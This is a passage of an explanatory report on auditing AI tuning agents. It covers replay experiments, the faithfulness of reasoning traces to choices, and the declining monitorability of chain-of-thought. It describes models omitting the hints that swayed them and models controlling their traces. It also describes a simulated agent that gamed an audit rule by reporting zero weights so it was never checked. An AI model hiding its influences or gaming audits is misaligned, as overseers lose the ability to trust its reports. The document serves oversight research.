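| Setting | Unchanged prompt | Scores rewritten | Scores permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout length | 14% | 11% | 50% |
| Data loss | 16% | 17% | 40% |
| Schedule | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Optimiser | 6% | 7% | 8% |

With an unchanged prompt, the agent chose a different rollout length about one time in seven. An auditor who replayed the edited prompt once and saw a new rollout length could easily have mistaken this variation for an effect of the edit.

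The model's choice of optimiser hardly changed when the scores were shuffled. The model may pick the optimiser from general knowledge and ignore the results. Alternatively, nearly all the earlier trials may have used the same optimiser, in which case shuffling the scores could not have made the alternative look better. Chan and Mora Jimenez ran no separate tests for individual settings and treat these percentages as descriptive.

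Contradictions in the shuffled prompts do not explain the effect of shuffling. Shuffling could give a configuration with a terrible loss curve an excellent score, and the model might have reacted to that mismatch. The researchers therefore also moved each score together with its diagnostics, so that the two still matched, and measured an effect of 0.080 compared with the unchanged prompt.

### A doubled learning rate that the average hides

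The same researchers also tested whether the model's first proposal, made before there are any results, depends on the description of the equation. They gave the model a description of the advection equation (pure transport), a description of Burgers' equation (whose solutions can form steep fronts), or no description, and collected 90 first proposals for each. They used each description with both target problems, so it was false half the time.

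The median learning rate was 0.0005 with the Burgers description and 0.001 with the advection description. The model chose exactly 0.001 in 80% of proposals after reading about advection, 39% after reading about Burgers' equation and 40% with no description. The probability of so large a difference by chance is about 5 in a billion. The last two percentages suggest that only the advection text changed the model's choice of learning rate. Unlike the Burgers text, the advection text included the equation's exact solution, so it's unclear which part of it the model responded to.

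The action distance barely shows this effect. The average distance between proposals rose by only 0.0025, about a thirtieth of what one categorical change adds. Doubling the learning rate adds 0.008, and many proposals kept the same rate under both descriptions. Chan and Mora Jimenez had set 0.05 as the smallest effect that would count in the permutation test. A model would have to change the learning rate about 63-fold to reach 0.05 through that change alone.

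They caught the effect because they had decided in advance to test the learning rate separately. An auditor should likewise separately test whichever hyperparameter the stated reason mentions. If the agent writes that it lowered the learning rate because of trial 11, the auditor should compare the learning rates across replays, and use the overall distance only to find effects that nobody predicted.

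The first proposals were also good. The median one had a lower validation error than 91.7% of random configurations for the same problem, and a default seed can't explain this because none was used. After 20 trials the agent beat random search in all 36 comparisons and TPE in 35. But the researchers don't claim that the agent's use of the description or the scores explains this advantage. They never trained with the replayed proposals, so nobody knows whether the permuted scores led to worse configurations.

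### When false results do no harm

A year earlier, a similar experiment had seemed to show that language models ignore experimental results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) studied agents that search for genes and molecules, and concluded that the agents "show no sensitivity to experimental feedback". In each of five rounds of the gene tasks, an agent chooses 128 genes from more than 18,000, then learns what happened when a laboratory switched each of them off. A gene with a strong effect counts as a hit. The researchers gave one version of the agent the true results and another shuffled results.

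With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found on average 78.8 hits on one dataset when given true results and 79.4 when given permuted results. On another dataset, the averages were 59.4 and 57.6. Two small open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, also did about as well with false results as with true ones.

False results could hardly have lowered the small models' scores, however. On four of the five datasets, about 5% of all genes are hits, so 640 random picks would find about 33. Qwen-2-7B found between 26 and 27 on each of these with true results, which is already worse than chance. Claude's 78.8 is far above chance, so the finding is more informative for Claude. It means that the agent's success came from what the model already knew about genes.

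In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with newer models and got the opposite result. In each of ten rounds, their agent chose 100 genes from about 8,000, looking for genes that alter a given feature of the cell's appearance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent found an average of 29.3 hits when given true results, 20.4 when given no results and 18.4 when given permuted results. Random picks found 11.0. Compared with giving no results, giving permuted results reduced hits most on some of the hardest features. On one of them, hits fell from 12.8 to 7.6 because the agent used its tests on families of genes that only appeared promising.

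Wainrib and colleagues offer three explanations for the disagreement: their model was more capable, their dataset had families of related genes that an agent could learn from, and they ran more repetitions. Their prompt may also have helped, because it supplied part of what the model would otherwise have had to learn. It instructed the model to look for relatives of successful genes and included a count, made by ordinary code, of the opening letters of successful genes' names.

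The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained little from the same prompt, with 21.8 hits when it saw true results and 20.1 when it saw none. However, about 45% of the genes it proposed after seeing results were not in the experiment's list, and the code replaced them with random genes. The rejected genes were real and came from the right families, so the model may well have responded to its results in proposals that the code discarded. An auditor could check this in the raw proposals but not from the number of hits.

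Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues tested this again in *Biology-in-the-loop* (September 2026), using 20 gene screens of many kinds. They hid the results from the models but kept the list of genes already tested. Their score compares the number of hits found with the number expected from random picks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.71 with results and 4.38 without, and GLM-5.1 scored 4.00 and 3.65. All the language models they tested did worse without results, which supports Wainrib and colleagues. But these two kept more than 90% of their score, so much of Gupta and colleagues' scepticism still holds.

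For hyperparameters, the closest comparison is a test in AgentHPOBench, where Huai and colleagues hid from Qwen3-32B the scores and logs of all trials after the baseline. The model's average score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, where 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and the share of tasks on which it beat the baseline fell from 60% to 50%. In reinforcement-learning tasks, the score barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.346. Because the test hid scores and logs together, it can't show which of the two the model had relied on.

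| Study | Model | Change to the results | Outcome with true results | Outcome after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, one gene dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | permuted | 78.8 hits | 79.4 hits |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | permuted | 29.3 hits | 18.4 hits |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | withheld | 29.3 hits | 20.4 hits |
| Edwards and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | withheld | 4.71 times chance | 4.38 times chance |
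| Huai and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | withheld | 0.148 | 0.052 |

All of these studies measure how well the agent did, whereas Chan and Mora Jimenez measure what it chose. If outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the agent's choices must have differed, since nothing else could have changed the outcome. But equal outcomes are only weak evidence that the choices were the same. An agent could pick an entirely different set of genes and find just as many hits, and a tuning agent could swap one good configuration for another. An agent could also use its results well in some tasks and badly in others, leaving the average unchanged. Gupta and colleagues showed that true results did not help their agents, but to show that the results did not affect the agents' choices, they would have had to compare the lists of genes.

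### Which part of the prompt mattered

To test the agent's stated reason, that trial 11 influenced its choice of trial 12, the auditor has to edit trial 11's entry alone. Permuting the scores across the whole history shows only that some of them matter.

Edwards and colleagues changed the inputs to AssayFormer, a small network they trained on past experiments to choose genes. In one screen it had seen results for 300 genes, 24 of them hits. Hiding all the results reduced the hits in its next batch from 11 to 7. They then hid one result at a time and found that the results for a few genes had done much to move certain candidates up the ranking. Even small shifts are visible because AssayFormer scores every candidate. With a language model, an auditor would need many replays to detect the influence of one trial among twenty, because the model gives only a proposal, which varies from one draw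 to the next.

A single edit can also miss a real influence. If trials 9 and 11 were both unstable, either one might be enough to make the agent lower the learning rate. Smoothing out only trial 11 would then not change the agent's choice, even though the agent was responding to instability. The auditor would have to edit both trials to detect this.

An auditor can also make up a trial history instead of editing a real one. Redko and colleagues gave language models the values of a simple two-dimensional function at ten random points and asked for the next points to try. The next proposal was always closest to the best point so far, not the most recent one. If a tuning agent behaves the same way, a reason that refers to the latest trial deserves checking, particularly when an earlier trial has the best score. However, the functions had no names or context, and a model may search differently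 when it recognises that it is tuning a learning rate.

The same researchers found that models ignored the size of the data when choosing a program's settings. They asked for small programs that run on graphics processors and stated the size of the data each would handle. The best settings, such as how many numbers the program processes in one block, depend on that size, but the models reused a few familiar settings whatever the size was. For one type of program, three combinations of values accounted for up to 78% of the answers. Telling the models to pay attention to the sizes made no difference, and the habitual settings made some programs up to 1.76 times slower than necessary.

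This negative result is useful because Redko and colleagues examined the settings themselves and varied the input over ten sizes. If a model with this habit wrote that it had picked a block size to suit the data, the explanation would be plausible and the consideration relevant, but the replays would contradict it.

### Dependence is not good judgement

An agent's proposals can change with its results without getting better. For example, an agent might copy the rollout length from whichever earlier trial has the score with the highest last digit. Permuting the scores would change its proposals, but rewriting 0.0129 as 1.29e-2 would not, because the last digit of the value is still 9. This agent would pass the permutation test despite choosing rollout lengths by an irrelevant feature of the scores. Chan and Mora Jimenez therefore claim only that their agent depends on the description and the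 scores, not that it uses them rationally or understands the physics.

Real agents can also respond to results and get worse. Redko and colleagues had models try to improve programs over five rounds, with error messages and timings after each round. The share of correct programs generally rose in CUDA, a common language for graphics processors, but fell in the much rarer TVM IR. On one set of tasks, gpt-oss-120b went from 44% to 60% correct in CUDA and from 34% to 25% in TVM IR. The researchers suspect that the models know too little TVM IR to use the feedback, but acknowledge that the CUDA and TVM IR tasks also differed in other ways.

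An auditor can test the agent's judgement by making an edit that has a clear right response. For example, if the edited history shows that every trial with a learning rate above 0.05 diverged, a sensible agent should propose lower values, and the auditor can count how often it does. Training with the proposals from both the true and the edited prompts would be a stronger test, but it requires extra training runs, which replays otherwise avoid.

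### Models that change behind a name

A replay can explain a logged choice only if it uses the same model that made the choice. Gupta and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of the gene-search agent they were testing, even with the agent's own code. On one dataset, the published result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 60.72 hits, whereas they got 31.6. They suspect that updates to the model caused the difference, but could not confirm this.

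To check whether the model changed during their study, Chan and Mora Jimenez recorded the system fingerprint, a code that the provider returns with each answer to identify the version of the system. The fingerprint was the same on every proposal in July and early August 2026, and they limit their conclusions to the model served in that period. An outside auditor has to trust the provider that an unchanged fingerprint means an unchanged model. The auditor may also be unable to control the randomness of the answers, because in thinking mode DeepSeek's model ignores settings such as temperature.

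Replaying the unchanged prompt partly checks whether the model has changed since the run. If the agent chose 0.02 in the log and the model now proposes 0.02 in most replays, the logged choice is typical of the current model. If the model never proposes 0.02, either it has changed or the logged choice was a rare draw, and in both cases an auditor can learn little about that choice from more replays. Important decisions are therefore best replayed soon after the run, while the model is still available.

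### Histories that could not have happened

An edited prompt can describe events that no real search would produce. Permuting the scores may assign the best result to a configuration that diverges every time. In a late trial, the agent's earlier choices may also stop making sense, because it made them in response to the true scores and now appears to have repeatedly moved away from configurations that scored well. A model might discount such a history or fall back on general knowledge, and its response would then be a poor guide to how it uses real records. Moving the diagnostics along with the scores removes the contradictions within each trial, but not those between trials.

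The problem is worse for agents that read their own earlier reasons. If the auditor edits the prompt to show that trial 11 went smoothly, but leaves the agent's note two lines below describing it as unstable, the model receives contradictory inputs. The auditor would have to rewrite the note as well, and every further edit makes it harder to tell which edit changed the proposal.

For a single trial, a more natural approach is to replace the unstable run's record in the prompt with one from a smooth run of the same configuration, so that the model reads a history that could have happened. Training varies by chance, so the auditor can retrain with trial 11's configuration, using other random seeds, until a run goes smoothly. This takes a few training runs and fails if the configuration is unstable every time.

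## Whether stated reasons match choices and internal computation

Suppose replays confirm that the agent is more likely to lower the learning rate when trial 11 is unstable. The agent could still explain its decision poorly, for example by naming the instability as its main reason when the best score so far mattered far more. To check, an auditor has to compare the agent's stated reasons with its choices and, where possible, with the computation inside the language model.

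Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, compared what agents wrote with what they chose in 13,484 reasoning traces. Their study comes closest to the case of a tuning agent, although their agents searched for good chemical reactions, proteins and materials.

### A tuning loop with chemicals

In one of the seven datasets, a configuration is a recipe for a chemical reaction. Each recipe combines one of 4 bases, one of 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the metal catalyst), one of 4 solvents, one of 3 concentrations and one of 3 temperatures, which makes 1,728 possible recipes. In each round, the model reads the recipes tried so far and their results, then proposes five more. A table of past laboratory measurements supplies the new results, and the search ends after ten rounds.

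This differs from tuning in ways that could matter. Every ingredient comes from a short list, while a learning rate can take any value in a range. The table also returns the same result every time, but two training runs with the same configuration can score differently.

Akke and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran each search 15 times with each of three prompts. The first prompt gave the full chemistry, the second replaced most chemical names with labels such as "ligand_1", and the third disguised the problem as a search over options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". None of the setups clearly beat the average statistical method across the datasets, but the researchers were mainly interested in how the models decided.

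### From prose to probabilities

To compare traces with choices, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5-mini, act as a judge. It read each trace and estimated, as a probability, how strongly the agent believed that each option belonged to the best recipe. For instance, when one agent wrote that it should probably choose 0.1 or 0.153, the judge gave 0.153 a probability of 0.45.

The researchers then calculated a second set of beliefs from the choices alone:

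belief in an option = (number of proposals that use it + 1) / (number of proposals + number of options)

Suppose there are four solvents, and three of five recipes use the first and two use the second. Adding 1 to each solvent's count gives beliefs of 4/9, 3/9, 1/9 and 1/9. The added 1 keeps the belief for an untried solvent from dropping to zero after a single batch.

Across six datasets, the beliefs from the traces had a correlation of 0.759 with the beliefs from the choices. The correlation held for every model and every prompt. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the options, was lower at 0.55. Akke and colleagues left out the seventh dataset, on mixtures of metals, because its options do not separate neatly.

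The judge could see which options the agent picked, and this may have inflated the agreement. The researchers' best evidence that the judge didn't simply copy the picks is that in 35% of batches, the agent never chose an option the judge had given the highest probability. For example, the agent that wrote about 0.1 and 0.153 did not use 0.153 in that batch.

Two other language models gave similar readings when they replaced the original judge, with correlations above 0.8, but Akke and colleagues checked this on only one dataset and one agent model. Judges that agree may also share the same errors. All three produced overconfident beliefs compared with the true results, and the researchers cannot tell whether the agents claimed too much or the judges read too much into the agents' statements.

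### Beliefs that swing too far

Because the beliefs were expressed as numbers, Akke and colleagues could also check whether an agent's words and choices respond to new results in the same way. They used the principle that a rational person should not be able to predict the direction of their next change of mind. If they expect the next result to raise their confidence in a solvent, they should raise it now.

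This property implies that a rational agent's total belief movement equals its total reduction in uncertainty, on average. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the agent's probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If an agent's beliefs about two solvents go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), the movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and the uncertainty also falls by 0.18, from 0.50 to 0.32. If the beliefs then swing back to (0.5, 0.5), the total movement reaches 0.36, but the agent is as uncertain as when it started. An agent that does this often is overreacting to its results.

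All five models overreacted, most of all to the first results they saw. The beliefs from the traces and the beliefs from the choices both showed this pattern. This agreement is better evidence than the correlation alone that the traces match what the agents do.

Errors in reading an agent's beliefs from text can also make the agent look inconsistent. If its belief stays at 0.5 but the judge reads it as 0.6 one round and 0.4 the next, the belief appears to change. In the study's simulation of a perfectly rational agent, such errors alone produced an excess movement of 0.024. A correction reduced this to about zero, and the real models still overreacted after it was applied. An auditor who uses a language model to read a tuning log would need a similar correction before concluding that the agent is inconsistent.

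### Agents that write about exploring

The traces were less reliable about how the agents searched. In 92% of them, the agent wrote about exploring, which means trying options to learn about them rather than to get a good result straight away. Akke and colleagues had the judge rate the intent to explore in each trace from 0 to 1, then compared the ratings with three measures of how much the batch explored:

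| Measure | What it captures | Link with stated intent, model alone | Link with stated intent, model with statistical tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | How many ingredients differ from the most similar recipe already tried | none | positive |
| Rarity | How seldom the recipe's ingredients have appeared so far | none | positive |
| Coverage gain | How many ingredients the batch uses for the first time | weakly positive | positive |

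The tool in the last column is a program that predicts the result of each untried recipe and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.

An agent can write about exploring while barely doing it. For example, if it swaps an untried solvent into the best recipe so far, it gains some coverage, but four of the five ingredients are the same, so the novelty is only 0.2 out of 1. The models stayed close to recipes already in their prompts in this way, and they chose recipes with less uncertain results than any of the statistical methods did.

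### Unable or insincere

Akke and colleagues conclude that the models sincerely intend to explore but lack the skill, noting that the agents mostly acted on what they wrote. When its prompt included the full chemistry, GPT-5.4 chose roughly 84% of the options it had called promising, 71% of those it wanted to explore and 15% of those it had argued against. Across all the models' traces, 94% of the exploratory ideas included at least one option that the agent then used.

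The 94% comes from a lenient test, because a batch of five recipes can easily include all three temperatures, and any idea that mentions a temperature would then pass. The figure is 78% under a stricter count, which requires an option that no other idea had recommended for its expected result.

The researchers also added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to consider how their choices could reduce uncertainty. This changed none of the exploration measures, which fits a lack of skill better than a lack of willingness. But a model might also write about exploring because people who describe experiments usually do, while a different process leads it to pick small variations on the best recipe. That would also explain the frequent talk of exploring, the missing correlation and the added sentence's lack of effect.

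The results with the tool are some evidence that the models' talk of exploring is more than a stock phrase, since it began to match their choices once they had estimates of uncertainty. However, the tool lets the agent pick a search rule, and some of those rules explore by design. If an agent writes "explore" and then picks one of those rules, its choices will match its words even if it has no idea which recipes are informative.

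In another version, the researchers removed the list of earlier recipes from the prompt and let the model learn about them only through the tool. They also had to switch off some of the tool's filters, which left the model fewer ways to impose its own preferences. The link between intent and exploration grew stronger, so the list seems to keep the models close to the earlier recipes. The researchers suggest that this effect could also explain why Gupta and colleagues' agents seemed to ignore shuffled results, because shuffling leaves the same candidates in the prompt.

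Auditors need to check a tuning agent's claim that it is "exploring a new region" against the log. The claim may be true of one setting, such as an optimiser the agent has never used, but misleading about the configuration as a whole. Auditors can calculate how far the new configuration is from the nearest earlier one without knowing what the agent intended.

### Hints that change the answer

A trace can also match the choice but leave out what influenced it. Researchers have studied this mostly with multiple-choice questions and planted hints. Turpin and colleagues used such tests in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and argued that traces are systematically unfaithful. In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied these tests to newer reasoning models. They found traces useful for monitoring but warned against relying on them alone.

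Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test with three small models before criticising it. They recorded a model's answer to a question, then asked again with a hint towards a different, randomly picked answer. Some hints were statements such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", while others gave the answer in metadata or marked it with black squares. If the model switched to the hinted answer, a judge checked whether its trace mentioned the hint.

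For every model, dataset and kind of hint, the trace did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the switches. Almost no trace mentioned the metadata or the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava consider this consistent with earlier studies.

The equivalent for a tuning agent would be a line in the prompt such as "the previous engineer liked 0.02". If that line leads the agent to move to 0.02, but the agent writes only about instability in trial 11, the log contains a plausible reason and omits the line that changed the agent's choice.

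### Omission or unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace can leave something out and still be faithful in what it includes. A network's calculations run to billions of steps, and any paragraph about them has to be selective. They therefore took the traces that had failed the hint test and applied two other tests:

| Test | What researchers change | A trace passes if |
|---|---|---|
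| Hint test | They add a hint to the question | It mentions the hint that changed the answer |
| Filler test | They replace the trace with three dots | The model's answer changes |
| Unlearning test | They train the model to forget one step of the trace | The answer it gives without a trace changes |

Many traces that failed the hint test passed one of the other tests. In many settings, more than 20% of them passed the filler test, and for one model up to 60% did. At least half of that model's eligible traces passed the unlearning test.

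These results show that a trace can be relevant even if it doesn't mention a hint. But the tests measure different things. A trace passes the filler test if the model needed it to reach its answer, even if its argument was a pretext. The unlearning test covers only cases where the model gives the same answer with and without the trace, so a trace that qualifies will usually fail the filler test.

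The researchers' other argument is that models often mention the hint if they get more chances. They generated 128 answers to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k traces mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of answers that switched to the hint, c is the number of those whose traces mention it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one model, this probability came close to 0.9 at k = 16 when the hint came from a professor. The other two models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three.

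The measure rises quickly with the number of traces sampled, even when most traces omit the hint. Suppose that 32 answers switched and only 4 of their traces mention the professor. A single trace has a 12.5% chance of mentioning the professor, but the chance that at least one of 16 does, which is faithful@16, is 95%. The 95% is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the model can ever report the influence, but an auditor with only one logged trace has a 12.5% chance of seeing it reported. The auditor could replay the prompt sixteen times and read all the traces for influences that the logged one left out.

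Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can change what a model writes in its trace, and that this text can then change the answer, even if the trace never mentions the hint. In the tuning example, the engineer's preference might lead the model to write a case against 0.04, and that case might lead it to choose 0.02. Zaman and Srivastava would count this in the trace's favour, with some justification, because the text helped to produce the choice. But someone reading the trace to find out why the agent keeps choosing 0.02 would not learn about the engineer's preference.

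### Reported weights and measured weights

An agent often gives several reasons for a learning rate and ranks them. An auditor can test the ranking by asking the agent how much each part of the prompt mattered, then using replays to measure each part's influence. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reported and measured influence in this way for five models from Alibaba and DeepSeek on four sets of questions.

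The model answers a question and gives each factor in it a weight from 0 to 1. The researchers then replace one factor at a time, three times each, and record how often the answer changes. If p_j is the reported weight of factor j, D_j the share of replacements that changed the answer and m the number of factors, the report's score is

1 − (1/m) × sum of (p_j − D_j)²

so that a perfect report scores 1. For a tuning agent that has lowered its learning rate to 0.02, the figures might look like this (they are invented for illustration):

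| Part of the prompt | Weight the agent reports | Share of edits that change the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 11 was unstable | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The best trial so far used 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Description of the hardware | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0, so the report scores 1 − 0.89/3 = 0.70. That seems high for a report that ranks the two main influences in the wrong order. An agent that answered 0.5 for everything would score 0.83 here and could never score below 0.75, because no measured share is more than 0.5 away from 0.5.

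In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models' average scores were 0.965 on arithmetic problems, 0.783 on questions that combine several paragraphs, 0.709 on questions about social stereotypes and 0.458 on questions that require unstated steps. They would have scored higher on the last two sets by answering 0.5 every time. The models could identify which numbers mattered in a sum but did badly where the influences were subtle. Choosing a learning rate after twenty trials is probably more like the harder sets.

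Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to reduce random variation in the answers. For a tuning agent that runs at a higher temperature, the auditor would again need replays of the unedited prompt for comparison.

In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options, such as loans, using weights the researchers had set for each feature, and then asked the models for those weights. The models reported them with some accuracy and became more accurate with practice, so models have some knowledge of what drives their choices. But the researchers could check these reports only because they had set the weights, and nobody knows the weights that ordinary training has taught a model to use when choosing a learning rate.

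### How text and computation come apart

Developers typically train models by rewarding right answers and text that people find clear and helpful, which does little to make models describe their own workings accurately. As with Hu and colleagues' searcher, a model can earn these rewards with an argument unrelated to how it made its choice.

Models also do much of their processing without writing it down. In Akke and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 persistently avoided the best ligand in one dataset whether or not they wrote out their reasoning, so the aversion does not require written reasoning. If a model writes a chemical argument against the ligand, it may be justifying a preference it already had.

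Reasons written before the configuration can influence it, unlike reasons written afterwards. Even then, the model may already have been likely to choose 0.02 before it wrote anything.

An auditor can check this with a version of the filler test. The auditor replaces the trace with three dots and asks for the configuration straight away, several times. If the model still proposes 0.02 as often as before, it did not need the written reasoning for that choice. If its proposals change, the reasoning affected them, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the sentence about trial 11 did.

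### Looking inside the network

Researchers who have a model's weights can compare its explanation with the computation directly. In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers traced in 2025 how one of their Claude models adds two-digit numbers. They found two calculations running in parallel, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

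The school method is correct and gives the same answer, so nobody could have found the discrepancy by checking the explanation against the sum. A tuning agent's statement that it lowered the learning rate because training was unstable could be wrong in the same way, if the network had just followed a learned pattern of halving the last value.

This kind of tracing has serious limits. The researchers study a simplified substitute for parts of the network because the original is too complex to interpret directly. The substitute misses some of what the original does, so a calculation they didn't capture could have contributed to the sum. Adding two numbers is also much simpler than interpreting a prompt with twenty trials, a dozen settings in each and several loss curves.

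A simpler method, the logit lens, translates the numbers in a network's middle layers into the words they make most likely. Zaman and Srivastava used it to look for ideas related to a hint in models whose traces never mentioned the hint. Finding "instability" in the middle layers of a tuning agent would show that the idea was present when the agent chose 0.02, but not that it affected the choice. Zaman and Srivastava therefore combined the lens with a causal analysis.

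### Models that need to write less

All these methods are easier to apply when a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, and newer models have to do so less often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

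One of the institute's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Nobody has published the same measurement for hyperparameter choices, but picking a learning rate from a short table of trials is much easier than a 40-minute competition problem. A model like this could plausibly choose the value without needing written reasoning and still write some.

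Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* called this lack of control reassuring, because a model that can't control its chain of thought can't easily hide things in it. The institute found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. It did not measure how often models leave things out without being told to.

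In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text in their initial training. Some changes in network design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning trace. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

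Traces are still worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring them can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring actions and answers alone. Developers may also be able to slow the decline in how informative traces are. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its trace carries information about its output. This training made traces more consistent with outputs, including in models whose earlier training had made their traces less informative.

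Such training would make a tuning agent less likely to argue for 0.05 in its trace and then put 0.02 in the configuration. It would do less to prevent the agent from giving a false reason for choosing 0.02, because a trace can predict a choice very well without showing what led to it.

### Agents that know what the auditor will check

Replays take time and money, so an auditor cannot test every part of every prompt. Zhang and colleagues show that limiting tests to the parts an agent names as important can reward the agent for naming nothing.

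In this model, the agent loses points for the squared error of each reported weight, but only if the auditor checks that weight. The auditor allocates checks in proportion to the reported weights. Because the auditor measures each influence with only a few replays, even an honest report differs somewhat from the measurement and loses points. An agent that reports zero for every weight is never checked, so it loses no points.

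Suppose that the instability of trial 11 and the best score so far each change the learning rate in half of all replays, and the auditor can check one of them with three replays. Measurement error alone averages 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083. An agent that honestly reports 0.5 for both therefore loses 0.083 points on average, while an agent that reports 0 for both loses none.

The researchers simulated an agent that always picks the report with the best expected score. It reported 63.1% of factors at their true influence and the rest as zero. A bonus for every factor reported made the agent overstate the influence of factors that had none. The agent was always truthful when the auditor fixed all the checks in advance, regardless of the report. Fixing only 10% of them in advance still produced about 98% truthful reports, without increasing the number of checks.

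The 10% threshold may be too low for a tuning agent. In the example above, the agent that reports 0 and 0 would, if checked, lose 0.25 for its false report as well as the 0.083. With 10% of the checks fixed, its expected loss is only 0.033, less than the honest agent's 0.083. For the honest agent to have the lower expected loss, the auditor would have to fix more than 25% of the checks, or use about ten replays per check to reduce the measurement error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold depends on the influences. It is highest for influences like these, which change the answer only some of the time.

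Real models followed these incentives mainly when the researchers stated them explicitly. When given a table of the expected points for each report, they nearly always chose the option that earned more, whether that meant hiding the factors or being truthful. They adapted much less when given only a description of the audit rule. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their choices drifted in the predicted direction, which the researchers treat as suggestive evidence.

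A tuning agent that gains nothing from passing an audit has no such motive, but it could acquire one if its developers trained it on audit results or kept rewriting its prompt until the audits came out well. An auditor can guard against this by randomly choosing some of the prompt entries to test, before reading the agent's reasons.

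## Tools that check an agent's decisions and claims against its logs

A tuning agent can read hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single task, and an auditor checking the run by hand has to read much of the same material. Developers have therefore built tools that read logs and flag the parts that deserve a closer look. Only one of the tools below was designed for automated machine learning. The others audit agents that write code, analyse data or carry out whole research projects, but they also have to compare what an agent wrote with what it did.

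### An evaluation agent for machine-learning pipelines

Du and colleagues, whose review of 23 systems found no measure of decision quality, proposed an "evaluation agent" in February 2026 to fill that gap. It reads the decision log, code, data and models of a run and does not interfere with the run itself. It has four parts:

- The Decision Assessor scores each decision from 0 to 100 on five criteria: appropriateness, consistency with earlier decisions, completeness, efficiency and risk.
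- The Reasoning Validator compares the agent's stated reasons with the data, the logged figures and the action the agent took.
- The Model Quality Assessor tests the trained model for more than accuracy, for example whether it copes with noisy data and treats different groups alike.
- The Counterfactual Analyzer estimates how the result would have changed if the agent had decided differently.

To test the Decision Assessor, the researchers took 125 decisions on five datasets and planted faults in 75 of them. The faults included scaling the data before setting the test set aside, shuffling a time series at random, and choosing a deep network for a tiny dataset. The assessor caught 68 of the 75 faults and wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 sound decisions, for an F1 score of 0.919.

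That score depends heavily on how common the faults were. With faults in 60% of decisions, a program that flagged every decision would get an F1 of 0.75. In ordinary use, faults are presumably much rarer. If 50 out of 1,000 decisions were faulty and the assessor performed as it did in the test, it would catch about 45 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so more than two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

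The planted faults are also textbook mistakes, which an expert can recognise from a description of the decision alone. According to Du and colleagues, the seven faults the assessor missed were borderline cases without such obvious signs. Most hyperparameter choices are also hard to judge from a description. For example, a learning rate of 0.02 is not a mistake in itself, and an auditor usually has to train a model with it to find out whether it was a good choice.

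Du and colleagues used rules to score the decisions in their test, although they write in one place that a language model judges each decision and in another that rules do. Their section on computing costs describes the tested version as "rule-based heuristics with calibrated noise rather than live LLM inference", and the Decision Assessor took 0.12 milliseconds, far too little time for a language model to answer. When the researchers repeated the test with 500 random seeds, the average F1 was 0.895, and only 14.4% of the seeds did as well as the headline figure. The experiment therefore shows that rules can detect the kinds of faults they were written for, but it doesn't test how well a language model would do the same job.

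### Half of the mismatches

The Reasoning Validator deals more directly with stated reasons. Du and colleagues tested it on 60 short pieces of reasoning that two people had each labelled. Twelve were valid, and 48 had one of four kinds of error. The researchers compared the validator with simple keyword rules and with a language model given no structured instructions.

| Kind of reasoning (12 pieces each) | Validator | Keyword rules | Language model |
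|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Invented fact | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Logical contradiction | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong number | 9 | 5 | 5 |
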